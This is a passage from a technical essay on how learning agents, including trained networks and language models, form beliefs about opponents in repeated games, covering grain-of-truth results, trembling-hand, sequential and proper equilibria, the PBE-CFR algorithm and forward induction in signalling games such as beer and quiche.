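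Suppose both show heads in the first round. Player 1 then sticks to heads and player 2 switches to tails. Having seen heads and then tails, player 1 rules out both constant strategies and becomes certain that player 2 is tossing a fair coin. Every action now looks equally good to player 1, who may keep showing heads and lose every remaining round. In the abstract of the published version, Nachbar describes the general outcome as each player choosing a strategy that the opponent "was certain would not be played".

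Adding more complicated strategies to the set doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply becomes more complicated too. Nachbar claims only that nobody can rule out failure, not that it is likely. Players whose beliefs already fit an equilibrium can both predict and optimize, but he objects that such beliefs assume much of what learning was supposed to explain. The later *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the conflict between predicting and optimizing to a broader diversity condition.

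Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's condition is stronger than necessary. For play to converge to equilibrium, players must learn to predict optimal play, but not every strategy in the set. Under this weaker condition, rational learning is possible in many of the games Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where players mainly want to match each other's choices.

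### When exact optimization defeats prediction

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) drop all restrictions on priors and learning rules, and derive an impossibility result from uncertainty about payoffs instead. In their version of matching pennies, the players win snacks and drinks rather than money, so neither knows exactly how much the other values each outcome. They model this by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff before play begins. Each player sees only the amounts added to their own payoffs.

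Suppose both players in matching pennies predict well. If player A will definitely show heads, B must expect this and will respond with a definite choice, which A should have expected in turn. But for any pair of definite choices, one player would do better by switching, so at least one of them must randomize. A strictly rational player randomizes only when two actions have exactly equal expected payoffs. After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so B can hold only finitely many different forecasts. If a payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the probability that it makes her exactly indifferent under one of those forecasts is zero. So in almost every round, at least one player makes a bad forecast.

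This simple form of the argument assumes players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead. They also give an example of a prior that looks broad but excludes what happens. Each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability, and the prior covers every value from 0 to 1. Each player's best reply is then nearly always a definite choice that depends on the history. Neither plays with a fixed probability, so each prior excludes the opponent's actual strategy.

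Individual forecasts can stay poor even when aggregate statistics look right to an outside observer. In a closely related rule called fictitious play, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past actions. When both players follow this rule in matching pennies, their long-run frequencies of play approach the equilibrium ones.

The proof assumes exact optimization, so it does not apply directly to a learned agent whose network gives every action some probability. Such an agent randomizes even when one action is slightly better. The result still shows that better reasoning alone is not enough to make opponents predictable.

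### A set that contains its own best replies

A player could try to predict a rational opponent by running the opponent's program. If that program also runs the player's, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues avoid this loop with a reflective oracle, an idealized device that programs can query about whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. That program can itself query the oracle.

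The oracle avoids a paradox here because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

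Now fix one such oracle and take all the policies that programs can compute with its help. Every ordinary computable policy is among them. So is a weighted mixture of the whole set, which is what a Bayesian agent uses to make forecasts. The best replies belong to it as well. To choose between actions x and y, whose expected values V(x) and V(y) lie between 0 and 1, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

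(V(x) − V(y) + 1) / 2

and asks whether this is more than 1/2. The oracle answers yes if x is better and no if y is better. If they are equal, it may answer at random, which costs the agent nothing.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains why this set of policies avoids the impossibility results. Nachbar's result requires every random strategy to have a deterministic counterpart, and some policies in the set have none. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can take any value in a continuous range, whereas here the possibilities are countable and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

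However, no program can compute the oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that one of these oracles is limit computable, which means a program can produce approximations that eventually become as accurate as desired, but nobody can tell when they are accurate enough.

A grain of truth is also not enough when the agent doesn't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe a dogmatic prior, under which the agent thinks that departing from a certain policy will very probably lead to zero reward forever. In their version of matching pennies, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. One agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Each could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but with suitable dogmatic priors neither ever tries, although both priors contain a grain of truth.

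Agents can escape this trap with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again, instead of averaging over all its hypotheses. This produces enough exploration that each agent's policy becomes approximately a best reply with probability approaching one. The guarantee covers only the histories that arise. Leike and colleagues state that the agents will generally not play best replies in histories they never see, and can't learn about parts of an unknown environment they don't interact with.

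### What later results assume

The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied to its agents but did not fully prove it. Wyeth and colleagues supply the proof and show that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. They assume that all players use the same reflective oracle, rather than assuming only a grain of truth. They admit that this assumption is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Pricing programs run by two different companies don't obviously fit either description.

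Division by zero can also occur in their construction. A program that forecasts the next step by dividing by the probability of the history may run forever if that probability is zero, and the oracle then supplies an arbitrary answer. This does not affect convergence, because such histories never occur if the probabilities are right. An agent that forecasts with a mixture of the whole set avoids the problem, because the mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. Its first reply to a surprise then depends on the weights in the mixture, as with the entry in round 1,000.

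In the work described so far, an agent predicts everyone except itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the agent also predicts its own actions, using hypotheses about the whole "universe" that contains it. It can then treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. For example, an agent that plays a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can expect that if it cooperates, the copy will too.

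Meulemans and colleagues assume a grain of truth, meaning that the real universe is among the agent's hypotheses. They satisfy this assumption with a reflective oracle and a set of hypotheses that includes every computable universe. Their agents converge to subjective embedded equilibria, in which each policy is a best reply to the agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These need not be Nash equilibria. The prior gives simpler universes more weight, and a universe is simpler to describe if its agents are alike. This should help an agent that meets copies of itself, but it could be misleading when the opponent has a different origin.

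Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies the theory to language models without relying on a reflective oracle. Kang argues that these models behave more like samplers, drawing a guess about the opponent from their beliefs and responding to that guess, and that they don't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff. He proves that such agents, with no further training, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium along almost every path of play. He also simulates five kinds of game, from a repeated prisoner's dilemma to marketing promotions, and concludes that off-the-shelf models reason in the way the proof requires.

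Here the grain of truth is an assumption. Kang also assumes that the agent considers a finite list of opponent strategies that observation can tell apart, so that its beliefs settle on one of them and its random guesses stop varying. That makes the first assumption more demanding, because a finite list must now cover the real opponent. He also excludes a class of games that contains rock-paper-scissors, where Norman found that the conflict between learning and optimizing remains. The theorem gives useful sufficient conditions, but it doesn't show that a deployed model's list contains the opponents it will meet.

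### The prior that training leaves behind

Designers rarely write a prior into a trained agent, but training can produce something that works like one. Suppose a network remembers earlier rounds and learns to maximize its average payoff against a pool of partners. Its best policy is to act like a Bayesian whose prior matches each partner's share of the pool. If three quarters of the partners that enter always play L and the rest always play R, the best first reply to an entry is l, because l is the better reply when the probability of L is above 2/3. If only three fifths always play L, the best first reply is r.

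This pool doesn't include an opponent that alternates between L and R. Against one, an exact Bayesian with the same prior would reach 0 / 0 in the second round. The network would still return a reply, but that reply would depend on how the network happens to generalize. The network gives every legal move a positive probability, but that doesn't solve the problem. The agent that lost every round to the alternating opponent also gave both moves a positive probability, but it gave no weight to the alternating pattern.

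For a language model, the pool is even harder to describe. Kang reviews research that treats in-context learning, a model's ability to adapt to its input without changing its weights, as approximate Bayesian updating over possible tasks. On this view, the model's prior comes from its training text. Kang also cites experiments in which small changes in wording affect how models play repeated games, and others in which models' decisions don't fit the probabilities they state. Asking a model what it expects of an opponent may therefore reveal little about the prior behind its actions.

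Deployment can also make a well-chosen pool obsolete. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to an AI system once it is in use, so the system no longer faces the behaviour it trained on. They call the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap. Their position paper does not measure the gap, but the entry example shows how large it could be.

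Suppose that 98% of training partners stay out, and that three quarters of the others play L. Answering l earns the agent 1.975 on average and answering r earns it 1.97, so training favours l by 0.005. Once opponents discover that the deployed agent answers l, they start to enter, because playing L earns them 3 and staying out earns them 2. The agent's payoff then falls to 1. The training data described the training partners correctly, but the reply the agent learned from it changed how later opponents behave.

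Kalai and Lehrer's theory allows for opponents that learn. A strategy can respond to the whole history of play, so a learning rule is a strategy, and a prior can give it weight. But a prior over a pool of partners whose policies stay fixed during each game gives no weight to opponents that learn during the game.

### Excluded or merely unknown

An agent may learn well even if its designer can't state its prior. If the training pool contained some alternating partners, the agent might recognize the pattern within a dozen rounds, even though nobody knows how much weight it first gave to alternation. The agent that loses to the alternating opponent forever does so even though its designer could write down its prior exactly.

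A designer who doesn't know an agent's prior can investigate it by playing scripted opponents against the agent and recording how quickly its replies improve. But if the prior excludes the real opponent, more measurement won't help the agent. The designer has to change what the agent considers possible, either by training it with more diverse partners or by replacing its prior during play once the evidence has refuted it.

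For the first several rounds, an agent that gives the alternating strategy a weight of one in a million looks just like one that gives it no weight, so short tests can't tell them apart. But the time needed to learn the strategy grows slowly as the weight falls. Even if the weight were 1 divided by 10 to the power 100, a Bayesian agent would think the alternating strategy more likely than not after about 190 rounds. Errors that persist through thousands of rounds therefore suggest that the prior excludes the strategy or that the agent isn't updating as a Bayesian would. If an opponent enters only once, the agent has no such chance to learn, and a tiny weight on the opponent's true strategy can lead to the same wrong reply as no weight.

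## First view: treat the unexpected move as a mistake

If the opponent in the entry example enters when the agent expected Out, the agent's model of the opponent may still be right, because the opponent may have made a mistake. A trader can type an extra zero, and a network can sample an action it gave a one-in-a-thousand chance. Neither event reveals much about the player's goals or what it will do next.

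Before the unexpected move, the equilibrium was the agent's best account of what everyone intended. A mistake doesn't contradict that account, because nobody intends a mistake. If mistakes are also independent, one doesn't make another more likely, so the agent can keep using the equilibrium to predict later moves. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) describes this idea, called backward induction, as the assumption that rational players pursue their future goals "no matter what happened in the past". An agent that drops the equilibrium after every odd move needs a replacement for it, and opponents may learn to steer the agent by making odd moves.

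An agent that treats the entry as a slip must still judge whether the opponent slipped into L or R before deciding how to reply.

### Trembles that shrink to zero

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, introduced the standard way to model slips, now called trembles. In a perturbed version of a game, every player must give every action at least some small minimum probability. Play can then reach every information set, so Bayes' rule always determines players' beliefs. A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one choice of minimums shrinking to zero, it is the limit of Nash equilibria of the perturbed games. Selten proved that every finite game in which players never forget what they knew or did has at least one perfect equilibrium.

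In the entry example, suppose every action has a minimum probability of ε. If the opponent means to play Out, it plays L and R with probability ε each, so p = 1/2. The agent then earns 1 from r and 1/2 from l, so it plays r as often as it can. Against this, the opponent earns 3ε from L, 1 from R and 2 from Out, so Out is its best choice. This holds however small ε gets, so (Out, r) is perfect. (L, l) is also perfect, because if the opponent means to play L, then R is only a tremble, p is close to 1, and l is the best reply.

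The minimums can differ. Suppose they are 3ε for L and ε for R. The opponent never plays R more than it must, because Out always earns more. So p is at least 3/4, the agent answers l, and the opponent switches to L. With these minimums, only (L, l) survives. (Out, r) still counts as perfect, because the definition requires only one suitable choice of minimums, and equal ones work. A theorist can choose trembles that support an equilibrium, but a trained agent's response depends on the trembles that occurred in its training.

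Selten's construction also makes slips independent. He treats each information set as if a separate agent made the decision there, with the same payoffs as the player it represents, so a slip at one information set is not evidence about slips at another.

### Beliefs as limits

Kreps and Wilson use trembles only to restrict beliefs. An assessment is fully consistent if some sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability converges to the assessment's strategies, and the beliefs computed from that sequence by Bayes' rule converge to the assessment's beliefs. A sequential equilibrium is a fully consistent assessment that is also sequentially rational.

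This leaves p free in the entry example. If the opponent plays L with probability 0.3ε and R with probability 0.7ε, then p = 0.3. If the probabilities are ε² for L and ε for R, L becomes ever rarer relative to R as ε shrinks, so p approaches 0. Any other value of p can be obtained in the same way.

Consistency restricts beliefs more when an observation could have come from one error or from two. Suppose player 1 makes an unexpected move, and player 2's strategy is then to play d rather than e. Player 3 acts next, knowing that player 1 deviated but not what player 2 did. Reaching player 3 through d takes one tremble, with probability about ε, while reaching player 3 through e takes two, with probability about ε². In the limit as ε goes to zero, player 3 must be certain that player 2 played d. Weak consistency would let player 3 believe that player 2 played e, as if player 1's error had caused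 another.

Perfect and sequential equilibrium can differ when payoffs tie. In a version of the entry example where the agent earns 1 after L whichever reply it gives, (L, l) is a sequential equilibrium, because both replies earn 1 if the opponent plays L and the agent believes p = 1. It isn't perfect, because the slightest chance of R makes r strictly better. Raising or lowering the agent's payoff for r after L by 0.01 would remove the difference between the two concepts. Lawrence Blume and William Zame showed in 1994 that they coincide for almost all payoffs. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove the same for sequential equilibrium and quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant of perfect equilibrium. Games that reward only winning and losing are an awkward exception for learned agents, since many moves in them lead to exactly the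 same result.

### Costlier mistakes

Equal trembles make all mistakes equally likely, however much they lower a player's payoff. In 1978, Roger Myerson proposed proper equilibrium, in which players make worse mistakes much less often than milder ones. If action x gives a player a lower payoff than action y, the player must choose x with at most ε times the probability of y. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as ε goes to zero.

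Suppose the agent in the entry example nearly always answers r. The opponent loses 1 by entering with R and about 2 by entering with L, so L must be at most ε times as probable as R. As ε goes to 0, so does p, and r is the right reply by an even wider margin than under equal trembles.

The argument is circular, though, because L is the worse mistake only if the agent answers r. If the agent answers l, L is the opponent's best move, and (L, l) is also proper. Properness does narrow the plans that can keep the opponent out. If the agent answers l with probability q, the opponent earns 3q from L and 1 from R. When q is between 0 and 1/3, L is the worse mistake, so p goes to 0 and the agent should never play l. When q is between 1/3 and 2/3, R is the worse mistake, so p goes to 1 and the agent should always play l. Only q = 0 and q = 1/3 remain, whereas sequential equilibrium allows any q up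 to 2/3.

*Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) objects that Myerson's thought experiment does not justify the assumption that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. The assumption seems fair for an opponent that takes more care when more is at stake, but wrong for a mistyped order or a corrupted message, whose frequency doesn't depend on how much harm it does.

Properness has a technical advantage over perfection. *Perfect and Proper Equilibria* (1996) recalls Eric van Damme's 1984 proof that if an equilibrium is proper in the table of complete strategies and payoffs, it satisfies a modified form of perfection in every game tree that produces this table. Redrawing the same game as a different tree therefore doesn't undo the result. With three or more players, an observation may be due to either of two opponents. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* ranks trembles across players, so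 that a tremble that doesn't lower its player's payoff is more likely than another player's tremble that does.

### Ranking positions by plausibility

Consistency defined as a limit is hard to check, because it requires finding a suitable infinite sequence or proving that none exists. In 2011, Bonanno proposed ranking positions instead. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) bases an algorithm on this alternative.

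A plausibility order ranks every position in the game tree, with ties allowed. An action can keep a position's plausibility or lower it, but never raise it. At every information set, at least one action keeps it, and the same actions do so at every position in the set. Chance moves always keep it. An assessment fits the order if two conditions hold:

- A strategy gives positive probability to exactly those actions that keep plausibility.
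- A belief gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible positions in the information set.

The assessment is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in Bonanno's sense, if it fits some such order, is sequentially rational and follows Bayes' rule wherever play arrives. This requirement is weaker than Kreps and Wilson's, but it still determines player 3's belief in the case with d and e. Playing d keeps plausibility and playing e lowers it, so player 3 must believe that d was played.

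In the entry example with the opponent staying out, L and R both lower plausibility, but the definition doesn't rank one against the other. So p is 1 if L ranks higher, 0 if R ranks higher, and anything in between if they tie. Replacing numerical trembles with a ranking makes the condition easier to check but leaves p as unconstrained as before.

### Computing an equilibrium with beliefs

Konicki and colleagues call their algorithm PBE-CFR. It adapts counterfactual regret minimization by leaving out the other players' probability of reaching an information set, so learning continues even where they never go. It runs as follows:

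1. Start every player with equal probabilities for all actions and equal beliefs over the positions in each information set.
2. At every information set I, compute the value of each action as the sum, over positions h, of the belief in h times the expected payoff from taking the action at h.
3. Add up regrets from these values and update the strategies by regret matching.
4. Update the beliefs. Use Bayes' rule at information sets that the new strategies reach. Elsewhere, build a plausibility order from the strategies and divide the belief equally among the most plausible positions.
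5. After the last iteration, average the strategies, giving each iteration equal weight, and compute beliefs for the average.

In the entry example, the opponent settles on Out after the first iteration, as it did under ordinary CFR. But the agent keeps learning. L and R are equally implausible, so p stays at 1/2, and every further iteration counts against l. In Osborne's version of the game, where r is worse than l after either kind of entry, the regrets would keep moving the agent towards l even if the opponent never entered.

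The convergence proof covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For these games, Konicki and colleagues prove that the regret at every information set is at most the payoff range times the number of actions, divided by the square root of the number of iterations. With a range of 10 and four actions, the bound after 10,000 iterations is 0.4.

The proof treats it as true by definition that the regret of the average strategy is no larger than the average regret during the run, but this step seems to need an argument. Suppose the opponent enters by L with probability 0.9 in half the iterations, and by R with probability 0.1 in the other half. The agent's belief is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so l is worth 0.5 on average and r is worth 1, and the agent's regrets lead it to choose r. But the average strategy enters by L with probability 0.45 and by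 R with probability 0.05, so p = 0.9 and the agent should answer l. Ordinary CFR avoids this because it gives more weight to iterations with more entries. The entry example isn't zero-sum. The algorithm may never behave like this in zero-sum games, but the proof doesn't explain why it wouldn't.

For their experiments, Konicki and colleagues generated about 1,200 non-zero-sum games from a four-outcome version of the card game Goofspiel and about 800 from a five-outcome version. Players could not see the chance events. For each solution, they recorded the worst local regret, which is the most a player could gain at any information set by switching to another action, given the beliefs there.

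| Iterations | Four-outcome games | Five-outcome games |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

Final payoffs in these games are on the order of 10, so the remaining regret is small, but it falls slowly. Running ten times as many iterations cut it by 30% in the smaller games and 15% in the larger ones. If regret fell with the inverse square root of the number of iterations, the cut would have been 68%. The algorithm usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

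Konicki and colleagues also tested whether better equilibria help to explore a game that is too large to write down. Their program builds a small model of the game, solves it, trains best responses to the solution and adds them to the model. In five trials on a Goofspiel variant, solving the model with PBE-CFR mostly led to better models than solving it with ordinary CFR. In 25 trials on a bargaining game, neither solver was clearly better. Konicki and colleagues suggest this is because most information sets in the bargaining models contained only one position, so the player had no uncertainty to form beliefs about.

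Leftover probabilities can still affect the algorithm's beliefs. In the published pseudocode, the final average includes the first iteration, in which every action had the same probability. The average strategy therefore reaches every information set with positive probability, so the last update uses Bayes' rule everywhere and never uses the plausibility order. This is harmless in the entry example, because the first iteration gives L and R equal probability. In a game where early iterations played one mistaken move more often than another, the final belief would depend on those frequencies.

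### Where trained agents get their trembles

Learned agents already have trembles because of how they are trained and built. A simple exploration rule picks a random action in, say, 3% of training games. Some equilibrium solvers impose Selten's minimum probabilities directly. A policy network usually ends in a softmax, which keeps every action's probability above zero by making it proportional to the exponential of a score.

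Training often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability more evenly. If the bonus has weight τ, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value / τ), so worse mistakes are rarer. The figures below are for the entry example near (Out, r), assuming in the last two rows that both players are trained with the same bonus.

| Source of trembles | Probability of L | Probability of R | p |
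|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration in 3% of games | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Minimum probability of 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.1 | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 | 0.00005 |

As τ shrinks, the ratio of L to R goes to zero, as Myerson's condition requires. Economists call this kind of noisy equilibrium a quantal response equilibrium. Konicki and colleagues cite a method by Theodore Turocy that follows a sequence of these equilibria to approximate a sequential equilibrium as closely as desired. They add that nobody has adequately shown that it works for large games.

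All four rows lead to r, but they can lead to different replies if the payoffs change. If the agent earned 0.5 instead of 2 from answering R with r, l would be the better reply whenever p exceeded 1/3. Equal trembles would then favour l, and the opponent would no longer stay out. With a small entropy bonus, p would still be close to 0, and (Out, r) would survive. A designer who chooses an exploration rule to speed up training may therefore also be choosing how the agent treats entrants.

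### When training noise chooses the reply

The main objection to this view is that a trained network's trembles often have no such simple source. A softmax gives both L and R positive probability, but their ratio can depend on the initial weights, the order of the training games and when training stopped.

Suppose that after one training run, the opponent's policy plays L with probability 0.001 and R with probability 0.004. An agent that uses these numbers as its model computes p = 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2, so r earns it 1.6 and l earns it 0.2. After another run that differs only in its random seed, the probabilities are 0.004 for L and 0.001 for R. Now p = 0.8, so l earns 0.8 and r earns 0.4.

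Both policies play Out in 99.5% of games, and they earn 1.994 and 1.991 against an agent that answers r. Ordinary tests would therefore show two equally good opponents, although the policies imply opposite replies. Policy gradients do lower both leftover probabilities, but the gradient on each action's score is proportional to that action's probability, so it weakens as the action becomes rare. The choice of reply also matters beyond the rare games with a slip, because opponents who learn that the agent answers l will enter on purpose.

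The probabilities don't satisfy the theory just because they are small. Konicki and colleagues point out that the sequence in Kreps and Wilson's definition is theoretical, not the series of policies that reinforcement learning or a regret-minimizing algorithm produces. A trained network is a single set of strategies with small errors, and no limit connects those errors to any player's tendency to make mistakes.

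One reply is to control the trembles. A designer can fix the weight of the entropy bonus, τ, train until the policy stops changing, then lower τ a little and repeat. If training converges at each step, the ratio of L to R depends on payoffs rather than on the seed. But as τ approaches zero, entries become too rare to sample. With τ = 0.1, 100 million games would contain about 4,500 entries through R and probably none through L, so a network trained on samples couldn't learn the small ratio accurately. Stopping at a larger τ keeps the estimates reliable, but the policies then make deliberate mistakes quite often. With τ = 0.5, the opponent enters in about 14% of games. If the game is small enough, a solver that works through the whole tree can use a much smaller τ because it doesn't need samples.

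Another option is to estimate the tremble probabilities from the opponents' past play. If entries are slips, past records may show how often each kind occurs, and p can be estimated from them. This seems the best option when there are enough past surprises to estimate from, as there may be with typing errors or faulty sensors. Without such records, the designer can at least recompute the agent's response under several plausible tremble ratios and see whether it changes. The strict version of this test requires an action to be optimal under all consistent beliefs, and neither l nor r passes it in the entry example.

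Even well-measured trembles may not be independent. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so an opponent that errs on an unfamiliar input may well err again on the next one, which will probably be unfamiliar too. The runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiments did not resume normal play after its first stumble. Selten's separate agents describe such an opponent poorly, because one of its errors probably does predict another.

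### Ignoring a surprise or discarding earlier inferences

In a longer interaction, an unexpected move can conflict with what the agent inferred from earlier moves. At least one of the moves must then be a mistake, and the agent has to decide which. *Strategic Observational Learning* (Migrow, 2023) describes two opposite rules for deciding.

Two players in Migrow's model repeatedly choose −1 or +1. A hidden number, equally likely to be positive or negative, determines which choice is better. Each player starts with a private, noisy signal of the number and sees the other's choices, but neither sees any payoffs until the end. Under the strategies he studies, each player simply makes the choice that looks better now. Once both make the same choice, they should stick to it forever, so a later switch is off-path.

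- **Belief inertia:** The player treats the surprising move as a tremble and doesn't update at all.
- **Belief reset:** The player keeps the surprising move as evidence and drops earlier inferences, latest first, until reaching a belief under which the move was possible. It then updates that belief with the new move. The earlier moves now count as the trembles.

Migrow proves that, if positive and negative numbers are treated symmetrically, choosing what looks better now is an equilibrium under either rule, however patient the players are. He shows why with a four-round example in which player a has a negative signal and player b a positive one. Player a could pretend to agree by choosing +1 in the first round, hoping to learn more about b's signal. But b then expects to choose +1 in every later round, which reveals nothing new. To learn more, a must switch to −1 and surprise b. Under belief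 inertia, b ignores the switch and keeps choosing +1. Under belief reset, b concludes that a's signal was negative after all, which a could have revealed a round earlier by choosing honestly. Player a has lost a round of learning and made a worse choice in the first round, so choosing honestly would have been better.

The rules can lead to different behaviour outside this model. Suppose a pricing algorithm has inferred from a year of high prices that a rival's costs are high, and the rival suddenly cuts its price to a level that would make no sense if its costs were high. Under belief inertia, the algorithm keeps its estimate and waits for the price to recover. Under belief reset, it concludes that costs are low. If the cut was a data error, resetting discards a year of good evidence. If the rival has found a cheaper supplier, inertia preserves a false estimate, and further low prices don't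 change it, because the algorithm treats each one as another tremble.

The more common mistakes are, the longer an agent can reasonably keep treating surprises as mistakes. Suppose the opponent in the entry example enters the market by mistake in 0.5% of rounds, independently each time, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a different kind of opponent that enters in every round. After one entry, the probability of the different kind is only 2%, so a mistake is much more likely. After two entries in a row it is 80%, and after three it is 99.9%, but an agent that follows belief inertia would still expect Out after a hundred.

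## Second view: treat it as a deliberate message

An opponent that enters three times in a row probably didn't do so by mistake each time, but the agent may not have to wait for three entries. Using forward induction, the agent can consider after a single entry whether a rational opponent could have had a reason to enter and, if so, what that opponent did and expected.

In the entry example, R always gives the opponent less than Out, so entering makes sense only for an opponent that plays L and expects l. The agent should therefore set p = 1 and answer l. An opponent that can follow this reasoning will expect l and enter through L, because 3 is better than 2, which rules out (Out, r). Answering r was optimal only if at least a third of entrants play R, and no rational entrant does. Myerson's condition on mistakes led to the opposite belief, because L is the worse mistake when the agent nearly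 always answers r.

The agent doesn't benefit from being known for this kind of inference, since it gets a higher payoff when opponents expect r and stay out. But once an opponent has entered through L, l is still the better response.

### Surviving every tremble

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens named forward induction in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986). Selten's perfection requires an equilibrium to survive one suitable choice of small trembles. Kohlberg and Mertens looked for sets of equilibria that survive every choice, meaning that each slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to the set.

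(Out, r) fails this test because it doesn't survive trembles that make L three times as likely as R. (L, l) survives all small trembles because each player would do strictly worse by changing its move. Kohlberg and Mertens also showed that a stable set contains a stable set of the smaller game formed by deleting a strategy that is never a best reply to any equilibrium in the set. Deleting R leaves L as the only way to enter, which gives the forward-induction argument again.

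This is a property of a set of equilibria, not an account of how a player interprets a move. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) quotes Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson's complaint that Kohlberg and Mertens never defined forward induction explicitly. Later work defined it in several ways, which don't always agree.

### Beer and quiche

Much of that work concerns signalling games, in which a sender with private information, called its type, takes an action, and a receiver responds after seeing the action but not the type. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), In-Koo Cho and David Kreps described a game in which the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver then decides whether to start a duel. The sender earns 1 for having the breakfast its type prefers, which is beer if strong and quiche if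 weak, and 2 for avoiding a duel. The receiver earns 1 for duelling a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise.

| Sender's type | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

In one equilibrium both types have beer, and in another both have quiche. The receiver doesn't duel after the breakfast both types choose, because nine senders in ten are strong, but would duel after the other breakfast. In the quiche equilibrium, the receiver must therefore believe that a beer drinker is at least as likely to be weak as strong. Bayes' rule doesn't exclude that belief, because nobody drinks beer.

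Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion does exclude it. For each unused message, the criterion compares each type's equilibrium payoff with the most that type could earn by sending the message, assuming only that the receiver responds optimally to some belief. If the equilibrium payoff is higher, the receiver must give that type probability zero after seeing the message. The equilibrium fails if some type would then gain by sending the message, whichever remaining optimal response the receiver chose.

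In the quiche equilibrium, the weak sender earns 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, while the strong sender earns 2 and could get 3. The receiver must conclude that a beer drinker is strong, and so won't duel. The strong sender then gains by switching to beer, so the equilibrium fails. In the beer equilibrium, only the weak sender could gain from quiche. The receiver would duel anyone who ate it, leaving the weak sender with 1 instead of 2, so the equilibrium passes.

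Wolitzky's *Lecture 3* (2024) describes the criterion as an unspoken speech in which the sender points out that only certain types would have a reason to send this message. It also reports an objection, the Stiglitz critique, that if players can make such speeches, the model should include the speeches and the resulting inferences. In the breakfast game, for example, once receivers take beer as a sign of strength, they take quiche as a sign of weakness and duel anyone who chooses it. The weak sender then earns 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so it drinks beer too. One beer drinker in ten is now weak, although the criterion had made the receiver certain that none were. The receiver is still right not to duel, but only because strong senders were so common from the start.

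Tommaso Denti reaches the same equilibrium without any speeches, by assuming that observing the breakfast slightly lowers the receiver's payoff. In the quiche equilibrium nobody drinks beer, so the receiver would stop looking and could no longer threaten to duel a beer drinker. Wolitzky shows that under this assumption the strong sender always drinks beer, and that the weak sender almost always does too as the reduction in payoff approaches zero.

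Learning models also support the intuitive criterion in signalling games. In one by Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg, newcomers try unused messages, receivers learn which types send them, and the outcomes that remain always satisfy the criterion. Yet in the entry example, experimentation could favour R, because R tests the agent's reply at a smaller loss. The difference seems to be that a weak sender already earns more than it could from beer, so it has nothing to gain from trying it. Forward induction therefore needs an opponent that is rational and isn't accepting a loss now to learn something useful later.

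### Types that could all gain

The intuitive criterion rules out only types that could not possibly gain from sending the unexpected message. *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (Banks and Sobel, 1987) proposed divine equilibrium, which also compares the types that could gain.

In an example adapted from theirs, a defendant is equally likely to be negligent or careful, and offers to settle a lawsuit for 3 or 5. If the plaintiff refuses, a negligent defendant loses 11 in court and a careful one loses 6, while the plaintiff gets 5 from a negligent defendant and nothing from a careful one. Suppose both types offer 5 because they expect the plaintiff to refuse 3. Both would gain if the plaintiff accepted 3, so the intuitive criterion doesn't exclude either type as the source of that offer. But the careful defendant gains from offering 3 if the chance of acceptance is above 1/3, and the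 negligent one only if it is above 3/4.

Under divinity, therefore, the plaintiff can't consider negligence more likely after a low offer than before it. Refusing an offer of 3 is worthwhile only if negligence is more than 60% likely, so the plaintiff accepts, and the equilibrium in which both types of defendant offer 5 fails. Under a stricter version called D1, the plaintiff must be certain that the defendant is careful.

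### Which assumption to give up

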